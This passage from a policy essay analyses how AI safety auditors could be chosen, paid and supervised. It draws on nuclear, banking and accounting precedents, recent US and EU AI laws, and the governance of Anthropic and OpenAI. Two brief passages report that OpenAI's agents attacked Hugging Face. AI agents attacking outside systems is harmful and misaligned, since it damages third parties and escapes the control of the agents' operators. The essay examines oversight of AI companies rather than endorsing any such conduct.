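Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, could find no analysis behind that figure. He counted lawsuits and found that opponents had challenged about 26 per cent of the EPA's rules, 35 per cent of its significant rules under two major laws, and six of the 12 rules it had negotiated. These counts give no support to the promise that negotiation prevents lawsuits. They are also not good evidence that it provokes them, because if the true rate were 35 per cent, six or more challenges out of 12 would still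 happen by chance about one time in five.

The time savings were small too. The 12 negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 for the EPA's more substantial rules generally. Counting three negotiated rules that were still unfinished would have eliminated the difference. An earlier claim that negotiation saved 11 months was based on only four rules. Negotiation also took more of the participants' working hours, which these averages don't measure.

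Some of the lawsuits came from groups that hadn't taken part in the negotiations. When furniture makers, their suppliers and environmental groups negotiated a rule on wood coatings, the environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals. The negotiators agreed to list chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry wasn't using. This affected the furniture makers little, but three chemical industry associations that hadn't been part of the talks sued. Negotiators can reach an agreement more easily when the burden falls on someone absent, and the absent party won't always have lawyers to challenge it.

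Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein think time and lawsuits are the wrong tests of negotiated rulemaking. They analysed interviews with participants in EPA rulemaking and concluded that negotiation was better at producing information, helping participants learn, building trust and making rules acceptable to the people who had worked on them. These are real benefits, but a rule can be acceptable to everyone who negotiated it and still be bad for the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* notes that researchers disagree about both the results and how to measure them.

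### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its teams include engineers on loan from other companies, who can recognize a badly run plant. INPO grades each plant and keeps its reports confidential, but it tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare.

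In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that another accident anywhere could have ruined every nuclear company, because the public doesn't distinguish much between them. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care about the worst plant in the country.

INPO's efforts weren't always enough. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the company's board, and its top executives left. Rees thinks INPO's influence depended on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

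American nuclear plants became safer after 1979, but the regulator tightened its own rules at the same time, so it's hard to say how much INPO contributed. Both also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years in which both were inspecting the plant.

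### Examiners who work inside the bank

Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic has compared METR's staff, have a less encouraging record. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of America's largest banks, and its examiners had desks inside them before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor, to carry out a review, as Beim (2014) told the Senate.

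Beim's report quoted staff who thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference". Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump* adds that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that avoiding confrontation would help. The examiners were following the cooperative strategy from Ayres and Braithwaite's game, but without becoming strict when a bank misbehaved.

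But much of what Beim found had little to do with where the examiners sat. Common Dreams (2014) describes a culture in which examiners feared contradicting their superiors and managers used layers of review to weaken findings. Complaints continued after the report. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at Goldman Sachs, released secret recordings of her colleagues, and senators discussed her case and similar reports about JPMorgan at a hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*). The New York Fed rejected her allegations.

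Statistical studies give a more mixed picture of closeness than Beim's interviews. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examines many American banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners gave the same banks worse ratings. State examiners seem to have been more lenient partly because they cared more about the local economy, and the study found no sign that hopes of a job at a bank explained the difference. Because the study compares two agencies, it can't show whether individual examiners become more lenient over the years. It does suggest that having two inspectors take turns can expose leniency that neither would have noticed alone.

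Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* that banks which received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans and didn't grow more slowly. All three worked at the New York Fed at some point during the research, so they have some interest in the answer. But if they are right, removing examiners from banks could do more harm than good, and a better reform would make it harder for managers to soften what the examiners find.

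### Who wrote the EU's code for AI models?

The largest experiment with engagement in AI regulation was the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act set out the model makers' duties in broad terms and left the details to the code. Independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting, which involved about a thousand participants, including AI companies, publishers, researchers and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

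The model makers' private workshops with the drafters had some basis in the Act. It says that these companies may "participate" in drawing up a code, while campaigners, academics and others may "support" the process. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had complained about the workshops, said that other participants could do little in the large online meetings except type short questions and vote for the ones they liked.

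The separate workshops in Brussels are defensible, since only these companies could explain which tests were practical. But campaigners didn't hear the companies' claims, so they couldn't correct them. Ayres and Braithwaite's third player is supposed to be in the room when the company makes its case.

Campaigners failed to keep discrimination among the risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. The December draft included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks the companies might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process, saying that companies had too much influence. In the final code, the companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must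 also look for others, including threats to fundamental rights.

The change may have been a concession to the companies. The drafters may also have concluded that discrimination didn't fit the Act's definition of a "systemic" risk, which concerns dangers specific to the most capable models. Outsiders could more easily tell if the drafters had published what the companies said in their workshops.

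The companies didn't win every argument. Google criticised the draft code in February 2025, partly because it required outside testing. The final code still requires makers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and authors and publishers complained that it did too little to protect copyright. Lobbyists have reason to complain whatever they get, so complaints from both sides don't prove that the code is balanced.

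The EU AI Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code wasn't ready or good enough, and a company that doesn't sign the code must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. These provisions probably kept most of the companies in the talks.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Engagement seems to have worked best where the people negotiating with the company were organised, had the same information as the company, and had the support of a regulator that could act if the talks failed.

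The companies are few and well organised, and the Frontier Model Forum speaks for them. The public has campaign groups that depend on grants and mostly lack technical staff, and evaluators that rely on the companies for access. A government could create a public advocate for AI, modelled on Florida's advocate for electricity customers, with a small staff, a right to see the regulator's files and a seat that companies can't give to a friendlier group. Its job would be harder than Florida's, because electricity customers mostly agree that they want lower bills, whereas people disagree about how much risk from AI is worth taking, and many of those at risk live in other countries.

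An AI version of INPO would need companies that feel responsible for one another's accidents. There are signs of this, as Anthropic also faced calls for outside checks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But in INPO's early years, most nuclear companies sold electricity in their own regions and didn't compete for customers. An AI company could gain business from a rival's accident, as long as the accident didn't bring strict rules for everyone. It would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect its systems.

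**Shared information.** In Florida, companies file their accounts and evidence before serious bargaining begins, and the Public Counsel can demand more. AI companies have no equivalent of standard accounts, and a claim that a model is safe may depend on thousands of test results that only the company has seen. The EU AI Office can demand these results, but the British and American institutes can't. Some of the evidence, such as instructions for getting round a safeguard, would also be dangerous to share widely. A few vetted members of a public-interest group could read it under terms like METR's at Anthropic, but they would still need to be free to tell the public if something was wrong.

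Close engagement works better when the regulator can credibly threaten to act. Having that power isn't enough, since Boeing's regulator could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash and didn't, but lacking it is worse. The EU's penalties give companies a reason to take talks with the AI Office seriously. Companies can leave talks with the American and British institutes without penalty, so they will agree mainly to things they were willing to do anyway, and an institute that values its access may present those as an achievement.

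Timing also affects bargaining power. Florida's utilities usually settled shortly before a hearing, sometimes the night before, because they had much less to gain from a deal afterward. If the law required approval before a company could release a frontier model, the company would be under pressure to reach an agreement as the release date approached. Where no approval is needed, the tester is under pressure instead, because the company can release the model whether or not the talks have finished.

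## How could AI auditors be chosen, paid and supervised?

METR relies on donors for its independence, but donors are unlikely to fund a whole profession of AI auditors. Someone else would have to pay, and whoever chooses and pays the auditors could influence them. Governments could license private auditors that compete for clients, or auditors could form an accredited profession like accountancy. Companies could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors, or the state could do the testing itself.

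| Design | Who sets the goals | Who approves auditors | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Government | Government | Company | Company | Partial protection from some legal claims |
| Accredited profession | An overseer, with government approval | The overseer | Company, on standard terms | Company, until someone finds a better way | Insurance and government contracts that depend on an audit |
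| Pooled fund | Public and professional standards | The fund | The fund | All companies, through a levy | A more believable report |
| State testing | Government | No approval needed | Government | Taxpayers | Permission to release, if the law requires it |

### A market of licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a very low chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, and license private organisations to achieve them. Each AI company would choose and pay one of these organisations. The organisations would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and any that failed to meet the government's goals could lose its licence.

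Fathom's plan for IVOs follows the same outline. Companies would join voluntarily in exchange for the partial legal protection. Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark would let a private regulator impose real penalties on its client, whereas under Fathom's plan any serious penalty would also cut off the IVO's own income.

### An accredited profession

Brundage and colleagues focus more on how much an auditor gets to see, and propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, an auditor can mainly judge a particular system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. Level 3 goes further in the same direction, and at level 4 the auditor can rule out any important deception by the company. They recommend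 level 1 for frontier AI in general, and that the leading companies reach level 2 soon. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible.

If auditors published the level with each report, readers could tell a thorough audit from a quick one. The levels also suggest that better payment rules could not prevent every misleading report. Even an auditor who took no money from the company could write one at level 1, because the company's records might have gaps, as OpenAI's first records of the Hugging Face attack did.

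The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few organisations have experts in all of these, so auditors could subcontract some of the work or team up with other auditors. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them stopped being true, for example because the company had changed the model.

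A nonprofit overseer, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), would hold auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have the final say over the overseer's standards. This arrangement would give auditors some independence from ministers, but the government could still insist on weak standards.

### What the new laws require

California adopted a voluntary version of the IVO plan in September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the assessed company's control. That company may pay an IVO "reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must also report each year on funding changes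 that affect its independence.

SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. If a company does hire one and is sued over harm from its AI system, a favourable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. That makes a lenient certificate less valuable, but it also gives companies less reason to pay for a strict audit. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a separate commission on AI standards and safety. The final law leaves the work to an agency whose head the governor appoints.

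A companion law, AB 1405, bans unregistered auditors from selling or carrying out the audits it covers from January 2029. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier, stricter drafts barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions neither ban, so auditors could apparently seek a job with a company as soon as they finish auditing it.

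From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic therefore couldn't use Goodfire as its auditor while it still owned part of the firm. The rule might still let it hire Faculty, whose parent company helps sell Anthropic's models, because a court might not count that relationship as a financial interest.

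The Illinois law also bans fees that depend on the audit's result. This stops the crudest form of pressure, but a client can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes.

Illinois auditors will mainly check whether a company has published a safety plan covering the required subjects and followed it. The law sets few minimum standards for what the plan must promise, so a company that promises little can pass by keeping its promises. The company may also redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security, and even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted copy.

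The most detailed scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It is one of 11 bills they made from their draft Great American AI Act. In that draft, the director of CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would give that job to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

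The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to have a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's plan and precautions were good enough and whether the company followed them.

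Several clauses would protect the IVO's judgement. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, and would describe any important limits on what it was allowed to see. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report that. The under secretary could review the company's redactions and order another assessment to check the findings. Congress's audit office, which the president doesn't control, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

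The under secretary could license an IVO only after finding that it had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is a stricter test than independence from one client. But AI companies would hire and presumably pay the IVOs, so an IVO that did no other work would get all its income from the industry. The bill leaves the question of how such an IVO could pass the test to later regulations.

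None of the four texts takes the normal choice of auditor away from the company.

| Law or bill | Is an audit compulsory? | Can the fee depend on the result? | Financial ties | Jobs with the audited company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | No | The IVO must manage them | No specific rule |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register | The official summary mentions no rule | Banned if likely to impair independence | Banned during the audit |
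| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, from 2028 | No | Banned in both directions | No specific rule |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes | No | Banned in both directions | No specific rule |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Yes, for the largest developers | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on audits of frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing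 office*. This would spare companies from conflicting rules, but it would also prevent states from trying other ways of choosing auditors.

### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have already developed AEF-1, a voluntary standard for their minimum working conditions. An evaluator could cite it when refusing a rushed job, but the company could then look for a less demanding evaluator. The standard could have more effect if regulators adopted it. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider standards that auditors have developed, and the Illinois law requires audits to follow "best practices", which still need to be defined. A rule based on AEF-1's estimate of 20 business days would set a minimum time for an audit, which the laws don't do.

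The open letter by more than 200 researchers asked companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. None of these laws requires this. If a company shut out one critic, the others would still evaluate it, and an unusually lenient report would stand out. The researchers also want evaluators to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

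California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should go further, by requiring embedded evaluators at the companies building the most powerful systems or by setting standards for an adequate audit. The group's report is due in November 2026. Embedding might help an auditor find more, but a company could still choose evaluators it liked unless the state also changed who selects them.

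### Can a licence keep competing auditors strict?

Scholl expects competing AI auditors to do as little as the rules allow. In many industries, customers would punish an auditor for that. Someone buying a building, for instance, wants strict fire codes because the building might burn down with them inside. But some customers of an AI company might welcome a light audit, since it lets the company concentrate on features and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

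Supporters of IVOs rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep auditors strict. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". The bill sensibly provides that an IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be too risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An auditor in doubt would therefore protect itself by reporting the problem, which is the opposite of the usual incentive.

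It is hard to find out that an IVO was wrong before a disaster proves it. Scholl notes that credit rating agencies also had something like a licence, and in his account the penalties for inflated ratings came about a decade late and never threatened the firms' survival. The threat to revoke a licence would work much better if the under secretary regularly ordered repeat assessments, but the bill allows these without requiring them.

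The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. After a disaster, victims could sue an IVO only over a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need "clear and convincing evidence". Some protection is reasonable, because a small auditor could neither pay claims from a disaster that killed thousands nor insure against them. But losing its licence would then be almost the only penalty a careless IVO faced. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, but only if the auditors follow established best practice and victims can still hold someone responsible.

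The FRONTIER Act's safety standard may be a bigger problem than the licence. A developer meets the standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected cost of $50 billion. The model passes if the IVO accepts the developer's claim that it is worth $100 billion to the country, but fails if the IVO puts its value at $40 billion. Under the bill, a private firm hired by the developer would make a judgement on which citizens disagree, partly from the developer's own estimates. It would be easier to hold an IVO to a numerical limit on the risk itself, with the government answerable for the number.

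Licensing also gives the government a new way to put pressure on auditors. Andrew Freedman of Fathom has argued that verifiers working to public standards could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. METR can now publish a finding that embarrasses the White House without risking a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need one to assess the largest developers, and the official who could revoke it would owe her job to the commerce secretary. But the bill limits her power by listing the grounds for revocation and providing for expert panels to advise her. A licensing body whose members serve fixed terms would be safer, though the Supreme Court has made such bodies hard to protect from the president.

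A legal requirement can also make companies less willing to cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they get an assessment only to satisfy the law. He thinks this can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes inside a company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both Californian laws, worries about companies that test models voluntarily to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can stop them from testing only for appearances.

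They could both be right about different companies. If audits became mandatory, a developer that already welcomes METR might start treating them as a legal formality, while one that admits no auditors would have to let one in for the first time. The effect probably also depends on how the duty is written. A company given a list of required tests may run only those, whereas an auditor who must judge whether the precautions are adequate can object to something that isn't on any list. The centre's guidelines suggest that auditors also examine the incentives inside a company, which are hard to reduce to a checklist.

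### How a pooled fund could work

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Koivula and Tlaie propose a version in which frontier AI companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each leading company would have contributed between $10 million and $50 million, which they say is similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and replace each company's assessors after a set period.

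Koivula and Tlaie's model is the TÜV, a German system of safety inspection that grew out of an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. More than 20 businessmen founded the association after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. An organisation that also insures a boiler loses money if its inspectors miss a fault, so it has good reason to employ strict ones. They hope that insurers will eventually reward good AI audits, but accept that this is hard when one accident could cause losses around the world.

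The following example uses their rate and five invented companies. The law requires all five to pay.

| Company | Yearly AI capital spending | Levy at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million |
| C | $40 billion | $20 million |
| D | $20 billion | $10 million |
| E | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Total | $230 billion | $115 million |

The fund buys two audits a year for each company, at a fixed fee of $8 million per audit. It draws the auditor for each one by lot from five qualified organisations, and a different organisation repeats one audit in five without knowing the first result. The ten audits cost $80 million and the two repeats cost $16 million, which leaves $19 million for the fund's staff and a reserve.

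Because a company can't replace its auditor in this scheme, the auditor loses no income by writing a harsh report. A company also can't consult several auditors and hire the most favourable, and auditors have no reason to compete on price or speed. The levy makes audits affordable for smaller developers, which weakens the complaint that safety rules favour the biggest firms. Company E, for example, gets $16 million of auditing for $5 million.

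The levy has to be compulsory. Company A provides about 43 per cent of the money, so if it could leave, the fund's managers would have to worry about displeasing it, and the organisation that chose the auditors would still depend on a company they audit. The companies could also influence the fund through its board, for example by keeping their harshest critics off the list of qualified auditors. Koivula and Tlaie want the nonprofit to take advice from both industry and civil society, which is safer than giving the companies enough board seats to control it.

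### What a lottery can't fix

Drawing auditors by lot works best when there are many of them. Suppose there are only five, and two are excluded from auditing company A, one because its staff own shares in the company and the other because it did the last audit. That leaves three in the draw, and once one is chosen, only two others could repeat the audit. Company A can easily guess who is coming and build friendly relations with all three.

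The same five organisations would also spend years checking one another. An auditor that exposed another's mistake this year might have its own work checked by that auditor next year, so all five could become a little more lenient. Bringing in auditors from related fields, such as computer security, would help, but training them takes time. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues think a proper evaluation may need specialists in subjects as different as privacy, mental health and physical safety.

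A single repeat audit also can't settle whether an auditor is honest. Suppose, as in the earlier example of auditor shopping, that an honest auditor misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time. If an equally good team repeats the audits of dangerous models, it will find a danger that the honest auditor missed in 16 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.8), compared with 80 per cent for an auditor who approves everything. One such miss is suspicious but could be bad luck, so the fund should repeat perhaps five of an auditor's audits before striking the auditor off.

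Each auditor in the example does two audits a year, and the fund repeats a fifth of them. Five repeats would take twelve and a half years, even if every model were dangerous. The researchers in Gujarat could compare hundreds of plants, but there are only a few frontier AI companies. The fund could repeat every audit, which would cut the wait to two and a half years and raise the levy from 0.05 to about 0.08 per cent. That seems a small price for the added protection. The main constraint would be a shortage of auditors, since they would have to do nearly twice as much work.

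A lottery doesn't stop a tester from hoping to work later for one of the five companies, whoever pays her now. Waiting periods like those in the early drafts of AB 1405 would reduce the temptation to favor a possible future employer.

Finally, the company still controls much of what an auditor sees. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." If the law required companies to admit whichever auditor the fund drew, auditors would no longer need to worry about being invited back. But a company could still delay documents or send an unhelpful engineer to an interview.

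The FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $1 million a day for denying an IVO timely access. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fine than hand over a document that was damaging enough. A court could also order the company to hand it over, but the IVO would first have to know that the document existed.

### Testing by the state

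A government laboratory avoids many of these problems because it has no clients or fees to lose. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of IVOs, rejects the idea that the government should simply fund CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet. The hope is that competing private verifiers will invent them sooner.

But to license auditors well, a government would still need many of the experts it would have needed to test models itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could license an IVO only after finding every element of its plan adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An office that couldn't design a good test would struggle to recognise one, and might approve whatever the most confident applicant proposed. The title of *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*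 points to the same weakness.

State testing also exposes the results to political interference, as CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests. If the White House can stop a laboratory from publishing, it can hide results without changing them. Making one public body the only tester would increase this risk, because no outsider could contradict that body.

A government laboratory might be more useful if it repeated the private auditors' work. It would need fewer staff than if it tested everything, and its staff wouldn't have to worry about the auditors checking their work the next year. The laboratory could expose an auditor that had been lenient. If ministers told the laboratory to be lenient with a company, the private report would still be available, provided the law required both to be published. These safeguards would fail if one politician could put pressure on both, so the official who licenses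 the auditors shouldn't also run the laboratory.

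## Who inside an AI company should receive the auditor's findings?

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send each report to a government official and to the company at the same time. The recipient at the company could be the engineer whose team skipped a test, the chief executive who set the release date, or an outside director who knows neither of them. Managers who receive a report about their own work can argue over its wording, withhold it until the model is released, and choose a different auditor the next year.

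In the earlier example of an auditor tempted to be lenient, honesty cost an expected $2 million and leniency an expected $1 million, assuming the managers the auditor criticised could replace it. If someone else made that decision, and a harsh report raised the chance of losing the $5 million client by 10 percentage points (also an invented figure) instead of 40, honesty would cost an expected $500,000, less than leniency.

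### What the law did for accountants

At companies listed on American stock exchanges, section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an *audit committee* of independent directors to choose the auditor and set its fee. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which can also dismiss it. Members may not take consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense, and it must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about the accounts.

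Listed companies also find it difficult to drop an auditor quietly. They must announce the change within four business days and describe any important disagreements from about the previous two years. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account.

Evidence is mixed on whether independent audit committees prevent false accounts. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) compared 88 companies that had corrected their published accounts in the 1990s with similar companies that hadn't. Corrections were less common where the audit committee was independent and met often. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 companies that corrected their profits in 2000 or 2001 with similar ones and found no link between corrections and the audit committee's independence. Corrections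 were less common where an independent director had a financial background, and more common where the chief executive came from the founding family.

None of this research used random assignment, and careful companies may prefer independent directors. Corrections are also an imperfect measure, because a vigilant committee may find more errors and so make its company look worse. Most of the useful comparisons date from before 2002, because a law passed that year required every listed company's committee to be independent. Even Enron had an audit committee of outside directors, headed by a former accounting professor.

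### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Section 301 covers accounts, not the safety of AI models. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is not a listed company. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that OpenAI's chief executive put off a share sale because of concerns about AI safety. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares, and its filing explains who would control the board that hears about safety problems.

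Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and Anthropic says the trustees now choose their own successors "in consultation with" the company. This gives Anthropic some say over who joins, though much less than a company has when it chooses its auditor.

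Four seats on the Trust were filled in October. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The first group of trustees had included Paul Christiano, who ran a nonprofit for AI safety research. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If Agrawal and Chadha's finding about financial expertise has a parallel in AI, the trustees' lack of AI safety expertise is a real weakness.

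Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at first elect one of the company's five directors, and was later to elect two and then three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors were now a majority of the seven.

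The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board may depend on the founders' consent. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press reports, the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. If the other six directors split evenly over a dangerous model, the seventh, whom the founders could have kept off the board, would cast the deciding vote.

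The founders also control the three ordinary seats. They jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many shares the public buys. The special share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Trust would then have the largest say in the company, but that could be decades away.

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) says that a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority rises as the Trust gains directors. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The number of votes employees have on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so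 they may worry less about their own wealth than ordinary shareholders would.

Reporting a finding to Anthropic's trustees would be a slow, indirect way for an auditor to get it acted on. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the company's filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, and they can't dismiss the chief executive. They can replace directors who ignore a warning, but that takes time.

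The more natural recipient is the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, whose two members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has gotten medicines past strict regulators, but he also has a large drug company to run. The law gives this committee no power over METR comparable to the power Anthropic's audit committee will have over the accountants once the company is listed.

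### OpenAI's committee and Foundation

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more explicit authority. OpenAI said that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he would have helped to judge his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

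In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised itself as a profit-making company under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company and gained the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop the release of a model even if the company's own rules would allow it.

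But when the new structure took effect, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who had approved a release for the company would have had to judge it afresh for the Foundation. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer, so he gets information without sharing responsibility for revenue. More directors in his position would make the Foundation a more convincing check on the company.

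Outsiders can't tell how the committee has used its power. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had stronger legal powers than either of these committees. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, its directors had no duty to raise profits, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

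Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. They admired Altman, but many also owned valuable equity, and the crisis put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him stayed on the board.

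The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But they couldn't make anyone keep working at OpenAI, and without its staff and Microsoft's computers they would have controlled very little. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. He was right in the narrow sense that the Trust can't suddenly dismiss the chief executive. But directors who tried to would face the same difficulty, because Anthropic's staff could also leave, and the company depends on Amazon and Google for much of its computing power.

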